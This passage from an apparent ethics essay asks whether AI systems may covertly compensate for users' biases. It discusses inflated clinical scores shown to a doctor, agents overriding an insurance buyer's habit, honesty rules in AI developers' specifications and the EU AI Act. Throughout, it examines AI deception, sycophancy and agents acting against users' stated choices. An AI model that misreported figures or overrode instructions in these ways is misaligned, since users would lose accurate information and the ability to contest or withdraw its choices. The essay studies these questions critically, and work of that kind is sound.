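Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, cite similar research and conclude that designers have no good reason to hide a nudge. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of such experiments, is more cautious and describes several methodological problems that limit the conclusions they support so far. One is that disclosure can mean a general entry in public records or a notice at the moment of choice. The defaults in the two experiments also weren't based on anyone's personal record, and a clinician might tolerate a ticked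 box that every doctor sees but resent one based on his own record.

If a default keeps most of its effect when users are told about it, a developer who can use one has little excuse for keeping it secret. The case for secrecy is stronger for false reports, and the experiments on defaults don't test those.

The closest evidence on false reports comes from *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices. Participants answered, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

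Like the participants in Li and Yin's experiments on altered explanations, most participants did not notice the problem, which here was that the AI's stated confidence was wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. People given accurate confidence figures improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points after seeing the advice, compared with 7.2 points for those with the overconfident AI and 6.5 for those with the underconfident one. People with the overconfident AI followed its advice more often, including when it was wrong.

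Overconfident advice helped people in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, perhaps because the advice was better. At 70% accuracy, the same overconfidence leads people to make more mistakes. A developer can't assume that a false display of confidence will help users just because they tend to underuse honest ones.

Li and colleagues then repeated the study with another 126 people and told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also learned after each practice task whether the answer was right, and saw the AI's overall performance at the end of practice. This time, 74% recognised overconfidence and 76% recognised underconfidence.

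A perfectly rational user of the overconfident AI would have subtracted about 10 points from its stated confidence and otherwise trusted it as before. But participants also lost trust in its predictions, and their average rating of them fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as in the first experiment. Participants followed less bad advice but rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve overall. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the feedback that came with it. But people with a well-calibrated AI received the same feedback and did not lose a significant amount of trust, so learning about the false confidence probably caused the loss of trust.

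If clinicians react the same way, the third row of the table is too optimistic. A clinician who discovers the extra 2 points may subtract 3 or stop looking at the scores.

Disclosure seems to have a different effect again when the AI flatters the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to take the user's side. Some participants saw no label. The rest saw one of three banners above the chat. The first stated that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm relationships and well-being.

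The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their inclination to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label significantly changed how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The paper's title slightly overstates the results. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect of interest. The strongest warning reduced people's sense of being right by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter. The evidence is firmer that the strongest warning did not increase willingness to repair the relationship, because the interval for that outcome excludes any improvement above 0.09.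 Every participant spoke to the flattering model, so the study can't show what share of the model's influence a label removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant because people readily believe that a bias affects others but not themselves. The banner put participants at the middle level of awareness. They knew that the chatbot tended to flatter users, but they weren't told which replies were flattery. If a hospital mentioned its policy once in a staff handbook, its clinicians could think less of the software without getting any better at recognising a false score.

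### One true belief and one false one

The other claim in the case for secrecy was that the clinician loses little by not knowing. The most interesting defence of this claim is that he will be wrong about something either way. Showing him a 9 instead of the honest 7 means he misjudges only the system's estimate, rather than the patient. He became a doctor to treat patients, so on this argument he would surely prefer the 9.

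That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an honest report always leaves people better informed, but it doesn't show that the clinician has not been deceived. Your unpunctual friend catches his train, but you have still deceived him about the timetable. The reply also leaves out where the false beliefs come from. The clinician's own habit produces his false belief about the patient, whereas the developer deliberately gives him the false belief about the estimate.

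He might forgive that if the false belief had no effect, as is mostly the case with the train, but in a hospital it affects decisions about patients. Suppose the emergency department recorded the patient's score as 7 yesterday, on a screen set up for a doctor without this bias. Today the clinician sees 9, concludes that she has become much worse overnight, and orders an urgent scan. Or he refers her to a surgeon and writes that the system rated her at 9. The surgeon reads scores correctly, so he prepares for her to be sicker than she is.

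The system's estimate is evidence about the patient, and the clinician uses it for more than the one decision the developer wanted to improve. To prevent the first mistake, the system would also have to falsely show him yesterday's score as 9. To prevent the second, it would have to change the 9 in his letter back to 7 without telling him, and he would then be wrong about what he had told the surgeon.

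### What else the clinician loses

If the clinician does not know about the adjustment, he cannot contest it. He may have a good reason for treating this group later than others, such as knowing that the treatment works less well for them. If he saw a note explaining that the system had raised the score because of his record, he could give that reason. Nallur and colleagues make the related point that users have no way to withdraw consent from software that learns by itself which nudges work on them. They imagine an electronic wallet that steers people towards better investments, and ask how someone who once agreed to this, perhaps by leaving a default in place, would know that they could stop it.

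The clinician also becomes worse at catching the system's errors. Doctors notice faulty software partly because what is on the screen doesn't match what they see at the bedside. If he compared a year of displayed scores for this group with how ill the patients turned out to be, he would find that the scores were 2 points too high. He might report this as a fault, and he would be right about the displayed scores. If the estimates later developed a real fault that also made them too high, he would have little chance of distinguishing it from the adjustment.

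Some evidence suggests that people find this sort of diagnosis difficult. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants received advice from an unhelpful AI assistant. Over four introductory rounds, its success rate in persuading people who disagreed with it fell from 56% to 35%, and they rated it much less reliable than a helpful assistant. It still persuaded 61% of them in the final round, significantly more than chance. When the researchers asked whether the assistant had made mistakes or had been instructed to argue for a wrong answer, participants rated both explanations similarly. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a clinician who noticed the inflated scores would not easily work out that they were deliberate.

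Secrecy also keeps the clinician from learning about his bias. Bovens worries that constant nudging could leave people less able to take responsibility for themselves, although he stresses that nobody can assume this without evidence and that it would be hard to study. The clinician's case is less speculative, because he cannot work on a habit he doesn't know he has.

Yet the doctor still has to answer for the decision. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, an author's commentary on a paper about AI and autonomy, warns that we may hold people responsible for choices that someone else's design has shaped. Suppose the system forecasts his bias wrongly one day and shows him a 7 for a patient whose true score is 5. He takes the 7 at face value, and she suffers a serious side effect from treatment she did not need. If the hospital's log stores only the system's estimate, the doctor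 will appear to have ignored a 5, and he will have no proof that he saw a 7.

The hospital could reduce some of these losses without telling him. A second doctor could see both numbers, look for errors in the estimates and keep a record of every display. That record would clear him at the inquiry. She could not contest the adjustment on his behalf, because she wouldn't know his reasons, and he would still learn nothing about his habit.

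### Could the hospital defend the policy in public?

Thaler and Sunstein borrow what they call the publicity principle from the political philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. To meet the same standard, the hospital would have to be able and willing to say openly that its software raises some patients' scores when the doctor reading the scores tends to underrate patients like them.

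A practice can pass this test even if it keeps individual cases secret. Airport security staff use software that sometimes projects a fictitious weapon onto the image of a real bag. They know this happens but don't know which bag will be next, and they find out afterwards from the software. The airport can defend the practice openly because knowing about it makes staff more vigilant, which is its purpose. If the hospital announces its score policy, however, clinicians have a reason to discount every score, and they start sending home patients with a score of 6.

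A hospital might still accept that drawback, or defend the policy to patients but not to doctors. Patients might well approve of software that gets them treated, but they would presumably ask why the hospital lets a doctor with a known bias keep making decisions without telling him about it. The hospital would need a good answer, for example that it had shown doctors their records and nothing had changed. The publicity test is useful here more because the hospital has to explain what else it has tried than because the test settles whether the secrecy is acceptable.

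Even passing the publicity test would not be enough. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that a nudge can satisfy Rawls's publicity principle and still be unacceptable, and that people who intentionally intervene in others' lives take on responsibilities that do not arise when things happen by chance. The hospital might be able to justify itself publicly even if the clinician had no way to find out about the adjustment.

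According to Bovens, a majority may give a government a mandate to nudge, but the minority who dislike it should be able to unmask each nudge. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 doctors vote for the score policy. The 20 who voted against it cannot tell whether the system is adjusting their own scores, and the other 80 cannot check that the hospital is using the policy only for the purpose they approved. Schmidt's *Power to nudge* discusses the broader fear that inconspicuous influence gives a government a kind of power that is hard to place under individual or democratic control. Schmidt answers that transparency and democratic oversight can prevent this, but a policy that depends on secrecy rules out much of that transparency.

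### The consent he would have given

A defender of the adjustment could say that the clinician would have agreed to it if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and they disagree about whether it has any force, since the person never actually agreed. Enoch (2017) argues that it matters when we care about consent for the sake of non-alienation (living by one's deep commitments), but not when we care about it for the sake of sovereignty (having the final say).

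The clinician's deep commitments include equal treatment, so treating the patient at 7 fits them, and the fact that he would have agreed helps to show this. But he also has a complaint about sovereignty, because someone changed the evidence for his decision without giving him a say. Telling him that he would have agreed does not answer that complaint. If a clinician sincerely believes that this group exaggerates its symptoms, hypothetical consent does not help at all, since he would have refused.

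Hypothetical consent seems most convincing when nobody can ask the person. Doctors treat an unconscious patient as they think she would wish because she can't speak. The developer could ask the clinician, but doesn't because the question would reveal the adjustment. That is true of a question about today's patient, but less true of a question about the policy, asked months in advance. If the clinician agreed to the policy then, his consent would be actual rather than hypothetical.

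What the user would have agreed to also depends on which options the developer imagines offering him. He may well choose to be misled if the only alternative is that patients go untreated, but he will probably prefer to see his record and correct himself if that is also offered. His hypothetical consent therefore supports secrecy only if open correction has failed with him or very likely would fail.

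The clinician might also accept the statistics but deny that they apply to him. Bovens calls this "exception" and points out that people who claim to be exceptions are sometimes right. The developer could ask instead whether the clinician would agree to the adjustment if he accepted the evidence about himself. But the more the developer has to imagine him reasoning better than he does, the weaker his hypothetical agreement is as evidence about the real clinician.

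### Honesty rules for language models

Anthropic and OpenAI have rules that would bar their own models from giving the false score. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". This includes white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. A Claude model that reported its own estimate of 7 as 9 would break the rule even if the patient benefited. Highlighting the symptom might also break it if the model did so to give a misleading picture.

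Anthropic also gives Claude a test for influence that doesn't involve false statements. If Claude is influencing someone in a way "it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the publicity principle, but applies to a single conversation instead of a policy. The ticked box could pass this test, since a model might readily explain why the box was ticked.

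OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly says that by default the assistant should not mislead the user, either by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The ban on withholding information is important for the clinician because it would cover a model that displayed an adjusted score next to a vague label such as "priority" and never mentioned his record. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It is less clear that this applies to compensation, where the goal is the developer's and the user may share it.

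Neither document binds the makers of other clinical software, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that a trained model follows it. If a developer rewards a model when its users make good decisions, the incentive to misreport remains despite the rule.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law takes a different approach, because its prohibition depends on harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group.

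The raised score plausibly meets every condition of the prohibition except significant harm. It is deceptive once the developer knows about it and leaves it in place, it deprives the clinician of the real estimate, and without it he would have sent the patient home. But the patient, whose real score is 7, gets treatment she needs, so there is no significant harm. If the system instead displayed her 7 as 5 to please the clinician, she might become seriously ill, and the prohibition could apply because it covers harm to people other than the user. Compensating for his bias could also be prohibited if the system predicted that bias so poorly that it regularly led him to perform dangerous operations on patients who didn't need them.

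The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 illustrate the threshold with a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and stop smoking. Users may find quitting unpleasant, but the Commission does not consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, so it falls outside the prohibition. Nallur and colleagues, who quote a recital from a draft of the Act, ask more of designers. They want evidence that a nudge benefits the person it influences, and they want that person to be able to see and refuse it, which neither the smokers using the chatbot nor the clinician could do.

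## Users who have delegated the choice

Some users ask an AI system to correct their judgement, and others hand whole tasks to an AI agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. A user who delegates to such an assistant has actually consented to something, so its developer doesn't have to imagine what she would have agreed to, although it is often unclear how much she has agreed to.

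### Four things a user can hand over

A user can make a choice herself and ask an agent only to carry it out, for example by telling it to renew a particular insurance policy. She can have the agent search for options, compare them and recommend one, but still make the choice herself. She can let the agent decide. Or she can ask it to correct errors that she knows she makes.

A user plainly authorises an AI system to compensate for her biases only when she asks it to correct her errors. Someone who asks for advice wants to make up her own mind using what the system tells her, so a false report defeats the purpose of asking. Someone who hands over a decision about insurance lets the system use its judgement about insurance, but she hasn't asked it to judge her biases.

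The same applies to a clinician who tells the system to settle routine cases. The system can then order treatment for the patient at 7 without showing the clinician a 9. It no longer has the usual reason to compensate for his bias, because he isn't making the decision. But if he has to approve each order, a system rewarded for good outcomes could again do better by displaying 9 on the approval screen, and his permission to settle cases doesn't cover that.

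### Two insurance policies

Suppose Maya needs home insurance. Policy A costs $1,500 a year and has a deductible of $250, which is the amount she pays towards a claim before the insurer pays the rest. Policy B costs $1,100 and has a deductible of $750. Ignore claims below $750, and suppose she never makes more than one claim a year. If p is the chance that she makes a claim, her average yearly costs are:

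- Policy A: 1,500 + 250p
- Policy B: 1,100 + 750p

A is cheaper on average only if 500p is more than 400, so p, the chance of a claim, must exceed 80%. Maya buys A every year, although her chance of a claim is 10%. At that rate, A costs her $1,525 a year on average and B would cost $1,175.

People buy insurance to protect themselves in bad years, so the average cost doesn't prove that Maya is making a mistake. But A gives her very little extra protection. In a year with a claim, she pays $1,750 in total under A and $1,850 under B, so A saves her $100. In a year without a claim, A costs her $400 more. A is worth buying only if a dollar in a bad year matters to her more than 36 times as much as a dollar in a good year, since 0.9 × 400 is 36 times 0.1 × 100. Someone who would spend the $400 saved by choosing B, and then be unable to find $750 in an emergency, might have a good reason to choose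 A. Maya has enough savings to pay either deductible and just dislikes the idea of a large bill.

If a user tells the agent to "buy a low deductible", she has made the choice and the agent only has to carry it out. It may tell her that the low-deductible plan, A, costs about $350 more on average than plan B, but if she doesn't change her mind, it should buy A. It must not buy B or pretend that A has sold out. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on when AI assistance goes morally wrong, counts paternalism as unjustified when the helper could have given the person the information she needed to make an informed choice. Here the agent could give her that information in one short message.

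If Maya tells the agent "Buy me insurance," she hands over the search and the decision without mentioning deductibles. The agent could reasonably choose B, as it would for anyone with her savings and chance of a claim, without any theory about her biases. But Maya has always had a low deductible and may expect another one, so the agent should ask her if it can reach her. Koralus recommends building assistants that ask people questions instead of nudging them towards a result, and a useful question would be whether she could pay a $750 bill without borrowing. If the agent can't reach her before her old policy runs out, it should tell her clearly what it has bought and how to cancel it.

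"Choose as I would" is ambiguous. Maya might want the agent to predict what she would buy, which is A, because she always buys A. Or she might want it to apply her standards more carefully than she does, which would favour B. If the agent can't ask, the literal reading is safer. She asked it to choose like her, and buying B would mean choosing like an improved version of her that the agent had made up.

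The instruction "choose what serves me best, even against my habits" authorises the agent to buy B, but not to tell her that B has a $250 deductible so that she won't worry. That lie would leave her unprepared for a $750 bill, and it is unnecessary because the agent can correct for her habit by buying B.

### The argument that delegation preserves autonomy

Suppose Maya gives this last instruction and the agent buys B. The argument that it has respected her autonomy goes as follows:

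1. People exercise their autonomy when they knowingly and freely authorise someone to act for them.
2. Maya has knowingly and freely authorised the agent to correct her habit.
3. The agent stays within what she has authorised.
4. So the correction does not infringe her autonomy.

The first premise draws on Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which describes consent in its fullest sense as autonomous authorisation. A person who consents in this sense understands what she is agreeing to, is not controlled by anyone, and intentionally gives someone else the authority to act, while taking responsibility for what she has authorised. Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form. If Maya had only accepted terms of use that mentioned "personalised recommendations", she would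 have consented in the institutional sense without authorising anyone to overrule her preferences about deductibles.

Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge that asking for consent can undo the benefit of a false score. An agent that makes the purchase itself avoids this problem, because it can buy B even if Maya knows that it will.

Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* explains why delegation might be reasonable as well as permitted. Raz thinks someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directions than by working things out yourself. Maya has reasons to save money and to protect herself against disaster. If the agent weighs these better than she does, then following it is a way of acting on her own reasons. In later work, Raz adds that this holds only where deciding correctly is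 more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would put home insurance in that category, but not marriage.

However, Raz's account cannot replace Maya's consent. The agent is just as good at comparing policies when she says "buy a low deductible", so if better judgement were enough to give it authority, it could ignore that instruction. The account also concerns directions that people can recognise and follow, and showing someone a false number doesn't give her a direction.

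Maya may also change her mind when the renewal notice arrives. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call an arrangement that binds a person's later self a "Ulysses contract". For example, someone with bipolar disorder may ask doctors in advance to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse treatment at the time. Maya could likewise tell her agent in January not to buy a low deductible in June, even if she asks for one.

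The crew respect Ulysses's earlier choice by overriding his present one. The best reason to side with his earlier self is that he predicted that he would change his mind and why. If he had begged for release because the ship was on fire, the crew should have untied him. Similarly, the agent has some reason to hold Maya to her January instruction if she asks for A in June merely because the thought of a large bill alarms her, but not if she has lost her savings since January.

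### Vague instructions and changed circumstances

It isn't clear which habits Maya meant. If the same agent books her holidays, it might conclude that she also overpays for direct flights and start booking her connections through distant airports. Gabriel and colleagues warn that the more autonomously assistants act, the greater the potential for accidents from misinterpreted instructions. An agent could avoid some of these accidents by correcting only the errors the user had in mind when she gave permission. Maya was discussing insurance, so her permission didn't cover flights.

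Asking the user about every unclear case would defeat the purpose of delegating. A sensible agent would ask more readily when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. *Beneficent Intelligence* similarly allows interference with choices too insignificant to affect a person's real freedoms or conception of a good life.

Even a clear instruction can become outdated. Suppose that next year the price difference between the policies falls from $400 to $40. A is now cheaper on average if the chance of a claim exceeds 8% (500p > 40). At 10%, A saves Maya $10 a year. She gave the instruction because she wanted to stop overpaying, so an agent that follows its purpose will buy A. An agent that treats it as a ban on low deductibles will make her overpay again, this time by choosing a high deductible.

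Maya's values might also change, which is harder for an agent to detect than a new price. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. Preferences about deductibles may be more or less stable than that. Either way, an agent that asked only once would eventually act on preferences its user no longer holds.

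### Taking the authority back

Maya's consent to continuing correction would mean little if she could not withdraw it. She can only withdraw it if she remembers that the agent is still correcting her, and an agent that works smoothly gives her few reminders. At each renewal, the agent could send her a short note to tell her which policy it bought, that this choice went against her usual habit, and how to choose the other policy.

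An agent might also mistake a user's attempt to take back the choice for the habit it is supposed to correct. If Maya asks for a lower deductible, the agent could treat her request as more evidence of her bias and search harder for reasons to refuse. Swaminathan and Danks describe a similar escalation, in which a user who keeps falling short of her own goals tries harder and the system compensates more in response. They think the user may eventually discover this and reject the system altogether.

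Ulysses contracts make this problem worse, because Maya isn't bound by a contract she can cancel at any moment and has no say if she can never cancel it. A delay is a reasonable compromise. Maya could agree in January that if she asks for a low deductible, the agent will wait a week, remind her of the cost and buy A if she still wants it. A week should be long enough for her alarm to pass, and she loses little by waiting if she has a good reason. In an emergency, such as the loss of her savings, she should be able to skip the wait by explaining what has changed.

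Maya's original consent may also have been less free than it seemed. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the delegation of consequential choices among the signs that a user's decision-making may be impaired, under pressure or at risk of replacement by the system. It associates this situation with coercive relationships, depression and heavy long-term use. Most people who delegate their choice of insurance are just busy. But if someone who is depressed asks an agent to make all of her decisions because she no longer trusts herself, her request is weak evidence that she has authorised it autonomously. An agent would respect her more by helping with the urgent decisions and returning the rest to her.

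### Choice engines and their critics

Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, gives an optimistic account of "choice engines", his term for AI systems that help people with their biases. In a 2024 draft, he writes that people give a choice engine some information about themselves and their preferences, and it recommends one or more options. It might point out to a car buyer that a fuel-efficient model costs $800 more today but saves $8,000 over ten years, which someone biased towards the present could easily neglect.

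Sunstein argues for personalising this help because uniform measures often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than the people they are mainly meant to help. Warning labels on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would pay about $1 not to see them. Some people would also pay not to receive reports on their home energy use. A measure can therefore improve the average choice and still make people worse off overall. A choice engine could in principle warn Maya about deductibles without warning a neighbour who has good reason to want a low deductible.

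In the draft, Sunstein distinguishes mildly, moderately and highly paternalistic engines. A moderately paternalistic engine for pensions might ask employees whether they are sure they want a plan with high fees, or make them click several times to get it. A highly paternalistic one might forbid the plan. The delay in Maya's agreement with her agent is also a moderate barrier, but she asked for it. Sunstein's engines could be "authorized or required by law", and an employee who has to use one has not delegated anything to it. A right to opt out preserves the employee's options, but having that right doesn't mean the employee has authorised the engine.

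In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects choice engines with the liberal case for freedom of choice. He treats John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek as the defining figures and emphasises their arguments about knowledge. Mill thought people know their own circumstances better than any outsider. Sunstein argues that personalised engines can respect freedom of choice and human dignity while helping people overcome bias and a lack of information. He also warns that self-interested designers could use them to exploit those weaknesses, and he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

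Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on Sunstein's paper, objects that Mill also valued choosing because it develops a person's judgement. Mill compared our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendations for a decade keeps every option but may lose the ability to assess them, which would make her right to opt out less valuable. She would also find it harder to notice if the engine began to serve someone else's interests.

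An older argument supports the opposite conclusion. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Mental effort is limited, so an agent that deals with Maya's insurance leaves her more of it for decisions she cares about. Danaher also discusses a reply from the writer Nicholas Carr, who doubts that people will save their effort for better things and thinks that heavy reliance on automation weakens the abilities needed for deep thought. Carr cites experiments on the "generation effect", in which people remember material better when learning it takes more mental work.

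The evidence for this sort of decline comes mostly from learning. The Cosmos Institute cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams taken without it. That is a serious loss for students, who were practicing in order to learn. Maya doesn't buy insurance to learn about it, and years of choosing A taught her nothing about deductibles. She has more to fear from an agent that takes over many kinds of choices, including those that make her think about what she wants.

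The essay's other, more damaging objection is about who decides what counts as a bias. Sunstein's engines are meant to recommend what people would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases", and the Cosmos Institute argues that in practice the engine will decide what those biases are. Its recommendations then shape what the user wants, so the match between the two looks like success. The essay calls this "constitutional drift". An agent that has bought B for Maya ten times might treat those purchases as proof that she prefers B, although she chose none of them.

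Maya's delegation partly avoids this objection because she named the error before the agent corrected it. It would avoid more of the objection if the agent kept a separate record of what she had said she wanted and didn't count its own purchases as evidence about her. The objection applies fully to an engine that diagnoses errors its user has never acknowledged.

Mihale-Wilson's *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (2025) reports a field study, with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios, of AI-based assistants that showed different levels of initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see these actions as reducing their autonomy.

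This last result suggests that loss of autonomy isn't the only reason people object to an assistant that acts alone. They might also worry about mistakes. Their acceptance of gentle steering doesn't show that it is harmless, since people can fail to notice a loss of control or decide that the convenience is worth it. The study gives developers reason not to assume that someone who welcomes an assistant's suggestions also wants it to act on them.

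### Predicting what a patient would choose

When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, relatives and doctors have to decide for them, and they often follow a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a claim that others ought to choose the same. The main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's well-being. The two standards resemble a user's instructions to "choose as I would" and "choose what serves me best", but the patient can't say which one they meant.

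When relatives choose for a patient and it is unclear which treatment is medically best, they identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). An earlier proposal was to predict the patient's preference from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age and gender, but critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose further training a language model on material about the individual, such as medical records, questionnaires and, with permission, emails. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how sure the patient would be.

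*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team has since built a similar prototype with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers consider this at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. It is harder to say what a predictor should do if the patient was biased.

Suppose Daniel was prone to framing, so that he accepted operations when doctors quoted the survival rate and refused equally risky ones when they quoted the fatality rate. He is now unconscious and may need an operation with the same odds. If an AI predicted his choice faithfully, its prediction would depend on how the hospital worded the question. Reproducing this bias would not respect Daniel, because whoever wrote the prompt would be making the decision. The hospital would do better to test several wordings and,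 if the answer changes, tell his family so they can look for other evidence of how he felt about risk.

Suppose instead that Daniel always put off unpleasant treatment and always regretted it. He would clearly have refused this treatment too, so predicting that he would accept it corrects his choice when he can't object. A developer could also pass off their own view of good treatment as Daniel's wish. But families follow substituted judgment out of respect for the autonomy a patient used to have, and choices that Daniel consistently regretted may express his autonomy poorly. Earp and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as choosing what the patient "would endorse if currently autonomous", which could support predicting either refusal or acceptance.

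The usual test for predictors favours those that reproduce people's biases. Researchers give competent people hypothetical medical scenarios and check whether the predictor matches their answers. If those answers contain a bias, a predictor that corrects for it scores lower. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a prediction reflects what the patient valued.

I think the predictor should report the choice Daniel would probably have made and, separately, any evidence that he would have disowned it. His family are the users here, and a secretly corrected prediction would mislead them about him. They may also trust the prediction too much, since language models can sound confident whatever the quality of their evidence, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge.

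Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes a system that would search a patient's records and messages for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, without making a prediction. Marchegiani argues that if such statements exist, families should read them directly, and that if they don't, a personalised predictor falls back on patterns in the general population while its output appears to represent the patient's own views. This dilemma is a little oversimplified, because many weak clues might together support a prediction that no single statement would. But showing the statements has a clear advantage for someone like Daniel, because his family could read his refusals alongside his regrets and decide how much weight to give each.

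Earp and colleagues (2026) also discuss having a predictor draft an advance directive while the person can still approve or change it. This would avoid much of the problem, because Daniel could read that he tends to refuse treatment and regret it later, and say whether he wants his doctors to follow that habit or correct it.

### Robots that understate a patient's effort

In all of these cases, an agent can correct someone's error without telling them anything false. Rehabilitation is different, because nobody can do a patient's exercises for them. Bambi Brewer and colleagues (2006) studied a hand therapy robot with a screen that gradually understated patients' force or movement, so that they had to push harder or move further to reach the same mark. The reasoning is that people recovering from a brain injury may stop short of what they can do because they believe they have reached their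 limit. In a made-up example, a patient presses with 12 newtons of force, but the screen shows 10, so he keeps going and gets more exercise than he would have attempted.

A patient who asks for therapy hasn't agreed to false readings, and neither has a user who asks for advice. But the therapist could ask the patient for permission before the first session, explaining that the screen will sometimes understate his effort and that he won't know when. The clinician could correct for a false score once he knew about it, but this patient would still have to push harder to reach the mark. The false readings should therefore still have some benefit after he is told about them, although he might give up earlier if he suspected that he had already done enough.

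The patient's permission would need limits, since he may be stopping because of pain or because more effort would injure him. The therapist should use the true readings to set a maximum force, and the patient should be able to stop at any time. After each session, the therapist could show him the true readings, and he would learn that he can do more than he thought.

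## When the decision falls on a patient or another third party

Ana lives on what she saves and Maya pays her own insurance bills, but the clinician's decisions affect his patients. If he wrongly sends home a patient whose severity is 7, she is the one who goes without treatment. Someone who objects to the savings app's false figure might therefore accept the false severity score.

The extra 2 points are for the patient's good, so compensation isn't paternalism towards the clinician. Swaminathan calls compensation a form of paternalism in one chapter of her thesis and denies it in the next. In the earlier chapter, she seems to use the word for any unwanted interference. Objections to paternalism rest on people's right to run their own lives, and a patient's treatment isn't part of the clinician's life in that sense. The clinician may still have other objections.

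### The argument from harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others. Swaminathan applies a similar idea to a judge. Whether he uses an AI system to counteract biases in his everyday choices is up to him, but his rulings affect defendants, and there she thinks correcting his bias may matter more than his autonomy. The argument for the clinician is similar:

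1. A person's claim to decide is weaker where others bear the harm.
2. A clinician holds his authority over treatment for the patient's sake.
3. So his autonomy gives little protection to decisions that his bias distorts.

The first premise seems to apply even to a clinician who merely fails to help. Mill thought people can harm others by inaction, although he wanted more caution about forcing them to act. A doctor on duty is a fairly clear case of someone who can do such harm, because the patient has come for treatment and may not get it from anyone else.

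The second premise is about the kind of authority the clinician has. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance has wide powers over the money, but she holds them for the child. If she invests badly and a court replaces her, she can't complain in the way she could if it took over her own savings. Ben can defend his £100 discount by pointing out that it affects his own old age, but the clinician has no comparable defence of the 2 points he takes off.

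The conclusion is plausible as long as it stays narrow. The clinician keeps other claims, such as the right to refuse to perform a procedure he thinks is wrong. But if his bias distorts decisions about one group of patients, the hospital can require a second signature on those decisions or give them to a colleague, whether or not he agrees.

### From losing the decision to being deceived

Defenders of covert compensation must also show that the developer may deceive the user, and this doesn't follow from limits on his right to decide for someone else. People can be entitled to honest information even when they aren't entitled to decide. A court may replace a trustee, but it may not send her forged bank statements to make her invest better. Airline passengers have no say in how the pilot flies, but a pilot who lies to them about an engine fault still wrongs them. Mill also denied that an interference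 is justified whenever it would prevent harm.

The second premise even counts against deception. If the clinician has authority for the patient's sake, he also needs accurate information for her sake, at least while he is her doctor.

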